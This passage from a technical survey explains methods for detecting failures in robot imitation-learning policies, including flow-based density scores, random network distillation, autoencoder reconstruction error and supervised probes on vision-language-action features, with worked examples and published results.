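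y_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(r(x_a))

t and r can be any neural networks, because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting them. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the entries of r(x_a). The halves swap roles from layer to layer. Training maximises the average log-density of the training data.

### Continuous flows and flow matching

A continuous flow replaces the stack of layers with movement over an artificial time s that runs from 0 to 1. A network v(x, s), the velocity field, gives the direction and speed at every point, and the embedding moves according to an ordinary differential equation:

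dx/ds = v(x, s)

The embedding is x(0), and the noise vector is x(1). Paths of such an equation never cross, so the map is invertible without any special layers. The log-density becomes

log p(x(0)) = log p_Z(x(1)) + ∫₀¹ div v(x(s), s) ds

The divergence, div v, is the sum of the derivatives ∂vᵢ/∂xᵢ and measures how fast the flow expands around a point. Its integral replaces the log-determinant.

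Flow matching trains the velocity field without solving this equation or computing a divergence. It uses the same procedure as training a flow-matching policy, but applies it to embeddings instead of action chunks and runs from data to noise. Because each embedding is paired with a random noise vector, many of the lines joining embeddings to their noise vectors pass through any given point, and the network learns their average direction there. Following these average directions from s = 0 to s = 1 still turns the distribution of embeddings into a standard Gaussian.

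In pseudocode, training and scoring look like this:

```
train on embeddings of successful demonstrations:
    repeat for a fixed number of passes:
        x ← a training embedding
        z ← a random vector from N(0, I)
        s ← a random number between 0 and 1
        y ← x + s · (z − x)
        loss ← ‖v(y, s) − (z − x)‖²
        adjust the weights of v to reduce the loss

score at each control step, using K integration steps:
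    y ← current embedding
    for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1:
        y ← y + v(y, k/K) / K
    score ← ‖y‖²
    raise an alarm if score ≥ threshold
```

### lopO and logpZO

FAIL-Detect computes two scores from such a flow. The first, lopO, is the log-density of the embedding, and low values suggest failure. The second, logpZO, is the score in the pseudocode, which uses the flow to map the embedding to noise and takes the squared norm of the result. For a standard Gaussian, log p_Z(z) is a constant minus ½‖z‖², so logpZO carries the same information as the first term of the log-density but leaves out the integral.

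That integral is hard to compute because an embedding with d entries needs d derivatives at every point along its path, and d is 6,732 for the spill-wiping robot. The usual shortcut estimates the sum of these derivatives from a few random directions, which adds noise. The derivatives can also be inaccurate even when the network predicts velocities well, because flow matching fits only the velocities.

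Xu and colleagues expected logpZO to outperform lopO for this reason, and it did. In 16 simulated comparisons on two accuracy measures, logpZO came first nine times. They report lopO's results only in a bar chart, but their counts of first places for the other scores leave at most one for lopO, barring ties. On real robots, logpZO came first in seven of 12 comparisons and lopO in at most four. No experiment isolates the divergence as the cause, so the explanation is plausible but untested. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per control step on a workstation graphics card.

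Scoring with only the noise vector is also common outside robotics. *It's not a FAD* (2025), on detecting unusual particle collisions, calls the vector's Gaussian log-likelihood the canonical anomaly score for flows. *MATCH* (2026) computes this score from the features of a frozen image encoder to find defects in objects photographed from several sides.

### How the score relates to distance

In the N(5, 4) example, the flow sends 11 to 3, so logpZO is 3² = 9. The squared Mahalanobis distance is also (11 − 5)²/4 = 9. The two scores agree whenever the embeddings are Gaussian, because the exact flow then subtracts the mean and rescales each direction by its standard deviation. The extra training a density model needs is therefore only worthwhile when the embeddings aren't Gaussian.

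If the logarithm of a skewed variable is a standard Gaussian, the variable's exact flow is the logarithm. It maps 0.05 to about −3 and 20 to about 3, so both points are equally far into their tails and score about 9, the squared distance from the Gaussian's mean. The original variable has a mean of 1.65 and a variance of 4.67, which gives the two points squared Mahalanobis distances of about 0.5 and 72. A detector using that distance would miss the point at 0.05.

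The flow helps less with separate clusters, as in the earlier example of two equally common routes around an obstacle, centred on −5 and +5. The clusters are symmetric around 0, so the flow leaves the point 0 where it is. The collision in the middle therefore gets a logpZO of 0, the lowest possible, as it did with a single Gaussian.

The full log-density does detect the collision, where it is −13.4, compared with −1.6 at the centre of either route. The entire difference comes from the integral that logpZO omits. In principle, lopO is therefore the better score wherever successful runs form distinct groups. In practice, this advantage depends on the divergence being accurate where training data is scarce.

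### One step or many

So far we have assumed that the detector follows the whole path from embedding to noise. Xu and colleagues describe this in their main text, but the procedure in their appendix takes a single step, z = x + v(x, 0).

At s = 0 the training point is the embedding x itself, which could be paired with any noise sample z. Since the noise averages zero, the best prediction of z − x is −x. A perfectly trained network would therefore send every familiar embedding to x − x = 0 in a single step. In the N(5, 4) example, one step takes 11 to 0 and gives a score of 0 instead of 9. Two steps give a score of 1.4, and ten give 6.7.

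A positive one-step score on familiar data therefore measures the network's error, and it works as an alarm if that error is larger on unfamiliar embeddings. This is a reasonable assumption, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately relied on it in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*. They trained a network to output −x for normal data and used the length of v(x) + x as the score. Their method ranked first in AUROC against 44 others on 47 tabular datasets. *Flownomaly* (2026) also evaluates the velocity only once, to recover what a defective object's normal counterpart should look like.

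If FAIL-Detect's published results come from the one-step recipe, they are good evidence that this kind of error works as a failure score, but only weak evidence that density does. Some later detectors follow the whole path. *Residual-Tail-Informed Flow Matching for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) integrates back to the noise and uses half the squared norm plus a constant as its score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) does the same for a surgical robot, but also gives the velocity field the earlier images and the commanded actions. Its score therefore measures how surprising the current view is after those actions, which a density of single embeddings cannot measure.

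### Scoring the curvature of the path

A single step is inaccurate because the velocity changes along the path. In the N(5, 4) example, the point that starts at 11 has a velocity of −11 at first and −2 at the end. Consistency flow matching, a training method designed for fast sampling, penalizes such changes. With a constant velocity of −8, a single step from 11 would arrive at exactly 3.

Xu and colleagues adapted this method into another failure score, which they call CFM. Training makes the paths of familiar embeddings nearly straight, so a bent path suggests an unfamiliar one. The score is the variance of the flow along the path. For velocities v₁ to v_K at K points with mean v̄, such a variance is

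(1/K) · (‖v₁ − v̄‖² + … + ‖v_K − v̄‖²)

Velocities of 2, 2 and 2 give a CFM score of 0, while 4, 1 and 1 cover the same distance but give a score of 2. CFM can be computed without a divergence, but it doesn't take into account where the path ends. An unfamiliar embedding that travels in a straight line to a very improbable noise vector would therefore score zero. CFM came first at most once in simulation, by the same tallies as for lopO.

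*PREFAIL* (2026), which studies lifting and placing objects, criticizes novelty scores of this kind for tending to flag rollouts as failures too early. This is a problem for any density model, because an embedding can be rare long before anything goes wrong, or in a run that succeeds.

### High density for unfamiliar images

Density has a poor record on images even as a test of novelty. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.39, where fewer bits mean higher density. The flow therefore assigned much higher density to the house numbers than to new images of the kind it was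 trained on.

Nalisnick and colleagues then split the log-density into its two terms. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term was higher by a wider margin. Omitting the volume term, as logpZO does, would not always solve the problem, because they also found it in flows whose volume term is identical for every input. In those flows only the Gaussian term can differ, so the house numbers must have had smaller noise vectors than the training images, and logpZO would have ranked them as more normal.

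One proposed explanation is typicality. In 512 dimensions, the squared norm of a standard Gaussian vector averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The density is highest at the origin, but random draws almost never land near it, because its squared norm of 0 is 16 standard deviations below the average. An embedding that the flow maps to the origin is therefore extremely atypical, but a one-sided threshold such as FAIL-Detect's would treat it as the safest possible embedding.

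*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a two-sided test that measures how far the log-density is from its average on the training data, in either direction. For Gaussian noise z in d dimensions, this distance is ½ · |‖z‖² − d|, so in 512 dimensions a limit of three standard deviations would accept squared norms from 416 to 608. The test checks both directions because abnormal inputs can also have high density. In a model trained on pictures of clothing, an all-black image had the highest density of any input tested, though the model never generated one. A covered camera could conceivably produce a similarly high density in a robot's detector.

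The two-sided test caught several of the difficult image pairs, but its success varied a lot between models. It also fails if the unfamiliar inputs have ordinary densities. For logpZO, the test makes sense only with the full path, because the one-step score of a familiar embedding should be near 0, not d.

### From pixels to features

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) gives a different explanation. A coupling layer achieves high density when it can predict one half of its input from the other. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a layer can predict a pixel from its neighbours whether the image shows a frog or a house number. House numbers are especially easy to predict because they have large patches of a single colour. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that the training objective cannot rule out high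 density on unfamiliar data, because for any density there is another that agrees with it on every training point and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of other points. The density a flow assigns away from its training data depends on its architecture and the form of its input.

If so, changing the input should help, and it did when they trained a flow on features from EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on a large set of photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, AUROC rose from 0.06 on pixels to 0.73 on features. On five other pairings it was at least 0.9998. The features have 1,792 entries and the images have 3,072, so the lower dimension is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

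Later work mostly supports using features, under some conditions. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) got competitive results from a pretrained classifier's features, but only after normalizing them and deliberately under-training the flow, with a single pass over the data. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) matched the best detectors of its time by fitting a diffusion model to features from pretrained encoders, but did poorly with convolutional encoders. The problem with flows on images is still open, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) addresses it.

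Robot detectors have the advantage of already using features. But most of the policies in Xu and colleagues' study have a convolutional encoder, trained with the policy on a modest number of demonstrations, and the flows train for 500 to 2,000 passes. The image results don't show how such embeddings behave. Frogs and house numbers are also much easier to tell apart than a firm grasp and one that is about to slip. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the image features. Those readings can be enough to detect a dropped object, but not an object placed neatly in the wrong spot.

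### RC-NF: a flow over object positions

*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the policy's embeddings with the positions of objects. SAM2, a model that outlines objects in video, tracks the relevant ones in video from a fixed camera. The detector samples points inside each outline and collects their image coordinates over 12 time steps. A flow with 12 coupling-based steps then computes the density of these point tracks.

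The flow is conditional, meaning that its layers receive extra inputs that change the transformation. One is the robot's state: its joint angles, gripper and hand position. The same object track can then be normal when the gripper is closed around the object and abnormal when it is open. The other is a vector that identifies the task. It also moves the target in noise space, so each task has its own Gaussian centred on its own vector μ_task:

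log p(x | robot state, task) = constant − ½‖z − μ_task‖² + log-determinants

The score is the negative of this. It includes the volume term, which coupling layers supply exactly, so the objection to lopO doesn't apply.

Zhou and colleagues trained the flow on 50 successful demonstrations for each of ten simulated household tasks and tested it on three deliberate faults: the gripper stays open when it should grasp, the gripper loses all friction and the object slips, and the robot moves a book towards the wrong compartment. The table gives the AUROC for each fault.

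| Detector | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| RC-NF without task vector | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| RC-NF without robot state | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 watching the video | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.85 |

Removing the robot state from RC-NF's inputs hurts detection most when the gripper stays open, because the object is then in the right place and only its relation to the gripper is wrong. Removing the task vector hurts most when the robot puts the object in the wrong compartment. Zhou and colleagues also added demonstrations of the three wrong placements to the training data as separate tasks, so that each movement was normal for some instruction. RC-NF performed almost as well as before, but without the task vector it fell to about 0.6,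 and FAIL-Detect fell to 0.5. Density models thus have the same trouble with mixed tasks as distance scores.

These figures are not comparable with an AUROC computed from whole rollouts. Zhou and colleagues label every moment before the fault as normal and every moment after it as abnormal, so a score that only rises with time would do better than chance. The faults are also sudden and artificial, unlike a policy's own gradual mistakes. On a real robot running π₀, the detector reacted when a drawer closed unexpectedly and when someone moved the ball the robot was carrying, but the paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates for these demonstrations.

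One check takes 87 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, including 50 for SAM2 and 30 for the flow. SAM2 needs a box around each object in the first frame. In simulation, the simulator provides exact boxes, while on the real robot they come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model. An error in Gemini's boxes would leave the flow tracking the wrong thing, and the simulated results don't include that risk. The ten task vectors are fixed before training, so an instruction outside the set has no Gaussian of its own to compare against.

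## Random network distillation and reconstruction error as measures of novelty

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a detector can use a network's error to measure novelty without estimating a density. An engineer trains the network on data from successful runs, using a task whose correct answer is always known, and the detector measures the network's error at each control step. In random network distillation (RND), the network learns to imitate another network that has random weights. An autoencoder learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it.

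### From exploring games to spotting failures

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced RND in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* to help agents that learn by trial and error explore video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. They gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. Earlier bonuses often used the error in predicting the next frame, but an agent could then get stuck in front of a television showing static, which never becomes predictable. RND instead uses the error in predicting a fixed random network's output for the current frame. This output can be learned, so the bonus fades as the frame becomes familiar. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

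In one episode, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, but also when it picked up an object or got past a difficult obstacle. A failure detector uses the same number as a warning, so it will probably react to both kinds of event.

### Two networks and their disagreement

The target network g has fixed random weights. The predictor f starts from its own random weights and learns to match g's outputs on data from successful runs.

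```
g ← network with random weights, frozen
f ← network with other random weights

train on embeddings of successful attempts:
    repeat for a fixed number of passes:
        x ← a batch of training embeddings
        loss ← average of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²
        adjust the weights of f to reduce the loss

score at each control step:
    x ← current embedding
    score ← ‖f(x) − g(x)‖
    raise an alarm if score ≥ threshold
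```

A linear example shows why the error grows away from the training data. Suppose an embedding has two entries, the target is g(x) = 0.8x₁ − 1.5x₂, and the predictor starts as f(x) = 0.1x₁ + 0.4x₂. In every successful rollout, x₂ is 0. Training moves the predictor's first weight to 0.8 but leaves the second at 0.4, because that weight never affects the loss. At the familiar point (2, 0), both networks output 1.6, so the score is 0. At (2, 1), the target outputs 0.1 and the predictor outputs 2.0, so the score is 1.9.

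If the target's second weight had been 0.5, the score at (2, 1) would have been only 0.1. Real versions therefore use many outputs, each with its own random weights, so a coincidence in one output has little effect on the score. Burda and colleagues relate this to an ensemble, a group of networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. For each output, f − g is a random function that training pushes towards zero where there is data. Elsewhere, the functions still have different values, and the score measures their spread.

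Theorists later proved a related result for uncertainty estimates built from random functions. These estimates never fall below the uncertainty that a Bayesian calculation would give, and they shrink to zero as data accumulates. This supports RND as a measure of novelty, but it is not evidence about whether a novel state leads to failure.

The score would stop measuring novelty if f learned to match g everywhere. In the example, any variation in x₂ during training would eventually bring the second weight to −1.5, and the score would then be 0 for every input. Burda and colleagues checked for this with handwritten digits, a much easier test than camera images of a gripper. They trained f on images of zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit, keeping the total constant. The error on new images of the other digit fell as its share of the training data rose, so f had not learned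 to match g everywhere.

### Training length and input scale

A network's prediction error can be high because it was trained on little similar data, because the correct output varies randomly for the same input, because the network is too limited to represent that output, or because training stopped short of the best fit. Random network distillation (RND) rules out random variation in the output, and a large enough predictor rules out limited capacity, but incomplete training still affects the score.

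In a linear network trained by plain gradient descent, each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction of variance σ² by 1 − ησ², where η is the learning rate. With the variances of 4 and 0.04 from the Mahalanobis example and a learning rate of 0.1, 100 steps remove almost all the error in the wide direction but leave 67% of it in the narrow one. After 1,000 steps, only 2% remains in the narrow direction. The error of a briefly trained predictor is therefore more sensitive to deviations in narrow directions, much as Mahalanobis distance is, and further training removes that sensitivity. Deep networks are more complicated, but a lower training loss need not mean a better failure score.

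The scale of the inputs matters too, because the target's frozen weights cannot adapt to it. Burda and colleagues subtract the mean from each input, divide by the standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They warn that without this step the target's outputs may barely vary and carry little information about the input. A robot embedding that combines image features with joint readings could have the same problem if one part has much larger values than the other.

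### Embeddings, actions or both

Robot detectors apply RND to three kinds of input. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, uses embeddings alone, and its score is called RND-OE, for "observation embedding". Both networks receive the output of the policy's frozen encoder, a vector of 64 to 512 numbers depending on the task. The target network has four layers, with widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 before the output. The predictor has six, with two further layers of 2,048 and 1,024 before its output. Römer and colleagues made the predictor slightly larger so that it could fit the target well on familiar data. They trained it for 250 passes over the successful rollouts.

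They also tried RND on raw images, which is closer to the original method, and found it significantly worse. They argue that this is because the encoder has already removed visual details irrelevant to the policy, and because starting from a trained encoder reduces the number of rollouts needed. Removing details helps only if the encoder has not also removed something that matters for failure.

The version in FAIL-Detect takes both the embedding and the action chunk as input. Xu and colleagues use the squared error as the score and give the networks the same architecture as the policy. For the nut-on-peg task, the embedding has 274 numbers and the action chunk has 160. Using both can reveal a familiar movement in the wrong situation, such as closing the gripper before it reaches the nut, even if the embedding and the actions are each normal on their own. But if the policy samples its actions,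 the score will vary slightly each time it is given the same scene.

RND-A scores the novelty of action chunks and raises an alarm when they look unreliable. Römer and colleagues adapted it from ReDiffuser, which samples several candidate decisions and uses RND to choose the most reliable. ReDiffuser was designed for policies that receive a compact description of the state rather than images.

The choice of input made a large difference in FIPER's tests. RND-OE caught 89% of failures on average but also flagged 55% of successes, while RND-A caught 43% of failures and flagged 20% of successes. Both used a constant threshold and almost no smoothing over time, so the threshold rule can't explain the gap.

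### Overfitting on a few rollouts

For the chair-pushing task, FIPER had ten successful rollouts to train on. Rollouts of this task last eight policy calls on average, so ten give roughly 80 embeddings. The predictor has about 21 million weights, so it can fit the target almost perfectly on those 80 embeddings without learning much about other successful rollouts.

Overfitting of this kind makes the error lower on the training rollouts than on new successful ones. If the error peaks at 0.02 in each training rollout and at 0.10 in each new success, a threshold of 0.03 looks safe during calibration but flags every new success. The remedy, as with a covariance matrix, is to calibrate on separate, whole rollouts. Holding out random frames would hide the gap because neighbouring frames are so alike.

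Römer and colleagues train and calibrate on the same rollouts. They acknowledge that the conformal guarantee strictly requires separate sets, but report that sharing worked well. However, RND-OE flagged 55% of successes, far more than the 1 to 10% they had calibrated it to flag. They attribute such gaps mainly to unfamiliar test conditions and suspect that separate, larger calibration sets would help. The published figures don't separate the effect of unfamiliar conditions from that of the calibration data.

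When the training set is small, the score also appears to depend on the random weights. On the chair task, RND-OE was trained on ten rollouts, and its true negative rate averaged 0.61 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30. A single RND model trained on so little data could therefore be a good detector or a nearly useless one. The flow-based score logpZO, fitted to the same rollouts, had a standard deviation of 0.03.

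FAIL-Detect trains on the policy's demonstrations and calibrates on separate successful rollouts, so the two steps share no data. Xu and colleagues note that methods like RND can be sensitive to network design. In simulation, their network is a quarter of the policy's size and trains for 200 passes. On real robots, they made it as large as the policy to improve performance, and trained it for 2,000 passes. Because they changed both size and training length, it isn't clear which helped.

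### Summing scores over a window

FIPER's sliding window adds up the w most recent scores:

ηₜ = sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋w₊₁

Suppose normal steps score 1, a successful rollout contains one odd step that scores 5, and a failing rollout scores 2 at every step once it goes wrong. No threshold on single steps can catch the failing rollout without also flagging the successful one. If scores are summed over a window of five steps, the successful rollout peaks at 5 + 4 = 9, while the failing one reaches 10. A threshold of 9.5 separates them, but the alarm comes only at the fifth bad step. In PushT, where the robot executes eight actions per policy call, that is 32 actions after the first bad step.

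Römer and colleagues compared windows of 1, 5 and 15 steps for logpZO and for the full FIPER detector, using a separate quantile threshold at each step. Longer windows greatly reduced false alarms and only slightly delayed detection. Across a wider range of window lengths and threshold rules, longer windows still improved accuracy but usually slowed detection.

The best window varies a lot between scores. For each score, Römer and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 50 steps with three threshold rules and kept the combination with the highest time-weighted accuracy across all tasks. The best window was 1 for RND-OE alone, 2 for RND-A, 15 for logpZO and 40 for PCA with k-means. RND-OE's success without smoothing is only weak evidence against windows, because its best threshold was constant. A constant threshold is set from the peaks of whole rollouts, so it already allows for isolated spikes.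 Windows matter more with a separate quantile at each step, which makes no such allowance. Choosing among 150 combinations by their results also makes the reported performance somewhat optimistic.

A very long window may sum the scores over the whole attempt. FIPER's final version uses windows of 25 and 50 steps for its two scores, but PushT attempts last at most 38 steps and chair-pushing attempts at most 22. The 50-step window is longer than any attempt in either task, so the sum keeps growing until the end. FIPER's time-varying threshold compensates by comparing each step with the same step in successful rollouts. Römer and colleagues found that, with a constant threshold, adding up all past scores could increase accuracy but made detection much slower, largely because the method detected failed attempts by their greater length.

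### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder consists of an encoder e, which compresses the input x into a shorter code, and a decoder d, which rebuilds the input from that code. Training on successful data minimises the reconstruction error, and the same error is the failure score:

s(x) = ‖x − d(e(x))‖²

An autoencoder's input can be an image or an embedding. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every entry of the code, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a code drawn at random from that distribution. A training penalty keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian. Wong and colleagues used the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder to detect anomalies in imitation-learning policies for mobile manipulation, in which a robot drives and handles objects.

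A diffusion policy can supply a reconstruction score without a second network. During training, it learns to predict the noise ε that was added to a demonstrated action chunk A from the noisy result, √α·A + √(1 − α)·ε, where α sets how much of the chunk remains. At run time it has no demonstrated chunk, but it can add noise to a chunk it has just generated and try to recover the original. For a single action A = 2 with α = 0.64 and ε = 0.5, the noisy value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. If the network predicts a noise of 0.4, subtracting 0.6 × 0.4 and rescaling gives (1.9 − 0.24)/0.8 = 2.08, close to the original. If it predicts −0.7, the result is 2.9.

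Lee and colleagues used the loss of a diffusion policy in this way to predict failures. Römer and colleagues object that the method doesn't carry over directly to flow matching. But a flow-matching policy has a similar training loss, so it should be possible to compute an analogous score, though that score might not predict failures. In both cases the loss depends on the random noise, so a stable score requires averaging the loss over several draws, each of which needs another pass through the network.

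### Autoencoders that also rebuild anomalies

The main objection to reconstruction error is that a good autoencoder may rebuild abnormal inputs as accurately as normal ones. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.04, the best linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps the first entry and replaces the second with its mean of 0. It rebuilds (0, 1) as (0, 0), and the error of 1 correctly flags a deviation that PCA with k-means would miss. But it rebuilds (100, 0) perfectly, although that point is 50 standard deviations from the mean. With a two-number code, it could copy every input, and the score would always be 0.

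A code that is too short therefore loses normal detail and raises the error on successful rollouts, while one that is too long allows anomalies to have a low error as well. The variational penalty partly solves this problem. If the code for (100, 0) is its distance in standard deviations, the penalty contains the term ½ · 50² = 1,250, which would reveal the anomaly. A score that uses only the reconstruction error omits this term.

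Random network distillation (RND) could in principle fail in the same way as reconstruction error, because a predictor that matched the target network exactly would have zero error on novel inputs too. This is probably less of a problem in practice, because a random deep network is harder to learn than a function that copies its input.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret raise this objection to reconstruction models in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, and also test an autoencoder. In their BotFails dataset, a person steers the robot through ten real tasks, such as pouring coffee and sorting screws. They also recorded a learned policy performing a soldering task by itself. The table gives the AUROC for single frames, counting every anomaly as positive, even a harmless one such as someone walking past in the background.

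| Score | BotFails | Soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL's matching score | 0.705 | 0.867 |
| logpZO | 0.652 | 0.826 |
| lopO | 0.583 | 0.762 |
| Autoencoder | 0.499 | 0.811 |

On BotFails the autoencoder does no better than guessing, which fits the objection. But it would get the same AUROC if it reconstructed normal frames badly, and the published results don't include the reconstruction errors needed to tell which explanation is right. On the soldering task it does well and even beats lopO, so reconstruction error can be useful. It may work better on a single repetitive task than on varied ones.

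### What FIDeL uses instead

FIDeL, the detector of Rolland and colleagues, is again based on distances. A frozen, pretrained image encoder turns each frame into one feature vector per image patch. From the demonstrations, FIDeL stores the mean and standard deviation of every feature for every patch and time step. It measures how well a current patch matches a stored one by their Euclidean distance after dividing each feature by its standard deviation. This is in effect a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features.

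Comparing patches position by position would penalise an object that had merely shifted, so FIDeL uses optimal transport, which matches all current patches to all stored ones with the smallest total difference. Suppose there are two patches, and each differs by 5 from the stored patch in its own position but by only 1 from the stored patch in the other's position. Optimal transport chooses the second pairing, so the average difference is 1 instead of 5. The detector repeats this for every stored time step and takes the lowest result as its score, which lets the robot work faster or slower than the demonstrator.

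If enough patches exceed their thresholds, a vision-language model receives the task description, the current frame, a matching frame from the demonstrations and a heatmap of the suspicious regions, and classifies the anomaly as harmless or not. This step matters because the true negative rate of the matching score fell by 23% when Rolland and colleagues counted harmless anomalies in the soldering task as normal. With the vision-language model as a filter, the detector had a detection rate of 86% and a true negative rate of 75% on single observations. The filter takes a lot of compute, so frequent false alarms from the first stage would slow the system down.

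The flexible matching can also miss errors in position and order. Two objects that have swapped places can look normal because each patch has a counterpart elsewhere in the image. Similarly, if a robot presses several buttons in the wrong order, every frame may still match some moment of a demonstration.

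## Classifiers trained on the internal features of vision-language-action models

Novelty scores measure how unusual an embedding is, not whether the robot is failing. A supervised probe learns to predict failure from labeled examples. Engineers run a VLA many times, record its embeddings, label each rollout as a success or failure, and train a small network to turn the embeddings into a failure score. The VLA itself doesn't change. The main difficulty is that each label describes a whole rollout, but the probe has to score every step, and much of a failed rollout can look normal.

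### Two small networks on the last layer

*SAFE* trains one probe for many tasks at once on a VLA's last-layer features, using only the outcome of each rollout. One version is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward network g with two layers. It looks at each embedding eₜ separately and gives an output between 0 and 1, written pₜ = σ(g(eₜ)), where σ is the sigmoid function. The failure score is the running total:

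sₜ = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ

With yᵢ = 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one, the training loss is

L_MLP = Σᵢ [ yᵢ · Σₜ (t − sₜ) + (1 − yᵢ) · Σₜ sₜ ]

The total sₜ can approach at most t, so the loss pushes it up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. In a rollout of 100 steps, p₁ is included in all 100 totals and p₁₀₀ only in the final one, so the first step has 100 times the weight of the last. In a failed rollout, the loss therefore gives the most weight to the earliest steps, when the robot is least likely to have made a mistake yet.

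A running total also reacts slowly. Suppose the network outputs 0.1 on normal steps and 0.9 after something goes wrong, and the threshold at each step is 3 above the average total of successful rollouts. Each bad step raises the total by 0.8 relative to that average, so the alarm comes at the fourth bad step.

The other version is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the embeddings in order and carries a memory from step to step. Its output is already the score, between 0 and 1, and it can fall again if the robot recovers. The loss is the usual cross-entropy:

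L_LSTM = −Σᵢ Σₜ [ yᵢ · log sₜ + (1 − yᵢ) · log(1 − sₜ) ]

The two losses lead to different scores when similar features appear in both successful and failed rollouts. Suppose that, after weighting, 30% of the training timesteps with similar features come from failed rollouts. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score for these timesteps is 0.3, so the LSTM learns something like a probability of failure. The MLP's loss is linear in each output, so it is lowest when the score is at one end of its range, which is 0 in this example.

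*SAFE* keeps both networks small, with 256 hidden units, and penalises large weights to discourage the networks from memorising the training tasks. Successes and failures are rarely equally common, so it weights each group by the inverse of its frequency. Training typically takes less than a minute, and scoring a step takes less than a millisecond.

### The "failure zone"

The idea that one probe could work across tasks came from a t-SNE plot in *SAFE*. It showed features of π₀-FAST from LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks. The t-SNE method places high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close together. Features from failing rollouts gathered in one region, the "failure zone", even when they came from different tasks. In one example, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, and then moved into it.

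The t-SNE projection doesn't use outcome labels, so they can't have caused the grouping. The plot is therefore reasonable evidence that the VLA's internal features are similar across many failing moments. However, t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve the sizes of groups or the distances between them, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a dense patch of points may come from a single robot that has stopped moving.

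The picture also doesn't show what the failing moments have in common. π₀-FAST's main failure on LIBERO is that its actions become unstable and the arm moves into odd positions, often out of the camera's view. These moments would look alike in any task, but by the time they occur, it is too late to prevent the failure.

OpenVLA often froze or shook in place, and its failures formed many small patches in the two-dimensional plot instead of one zone. The MLP still reached an AUROC of 0.73 on unseen tasks, so a probe can find a separation that the plot doesn't show. On a real Franka arm running π₀-FAST, successes and failures overlapped in the plot, and the MLP's AUROC fell from 0.87 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones. *SAFE* attributes this to the greater variety of the real tasks, whose failures may have no common meaning.

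In one test with π₀-FAST on LIBERO-10, the MLP caught 40% of the failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. It presumably detected something about the scene or the instruction, such as a task that the policy often fails. Such an early alarm can be useful to an operator, but it predicts the task's difficulty rather than responding to the robot's behaviour.

### Labelling the steps of a failed rollout

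*SAFE* labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure. Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that a probe trained this way learns to recognise the aftermath of a failure, such as an object lying on the floor, instead of the signs that precede it. To test this, they trained their own probe, VLA-TuG, with four labelling schemes. One labels the whole rollout, as *SAFE* does. The other three use the annotated failure time, and two of those also use a window of 2.4 seconds before it. The table shows the labels for an invented failed rollout of ten steps, with the failure at step 7 and a window of two steps.

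| Scheme | Steps 1–4 | Steps 5–7 | Steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | failure | failure | left out |
| Onset window | normal | failure | left out |
| Onset window and aftermath | normal | failure | failure |
| Whole rollout | failure | failure | failure |

All steps of successful rollouts count as normal. The pre-onset scheme leaves out the steps after a failure, because labelling them normal would wrongly teach the probe to give low scores to scenes that show an obvious failure.

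Labeling steps 1 to 4 as failures is reasonable even though nothing has gone wrong yet, because VLA-TuG trains its probe with cross-entropy. This loss is lowest when the score for each kind of moment equals the weighted share of such moments that come from failed rollouts. Opening steps that look the same in successes and failures therefore get a middling score, while a slightly crooked approach gets a higher one if it often ends in a missed grasp. With these labels, the probe estimates how often similar moments lead to failure, as a failure predictor should. With the onset window, it instead predicts whether a failure is due within the next 2.4 seconds.

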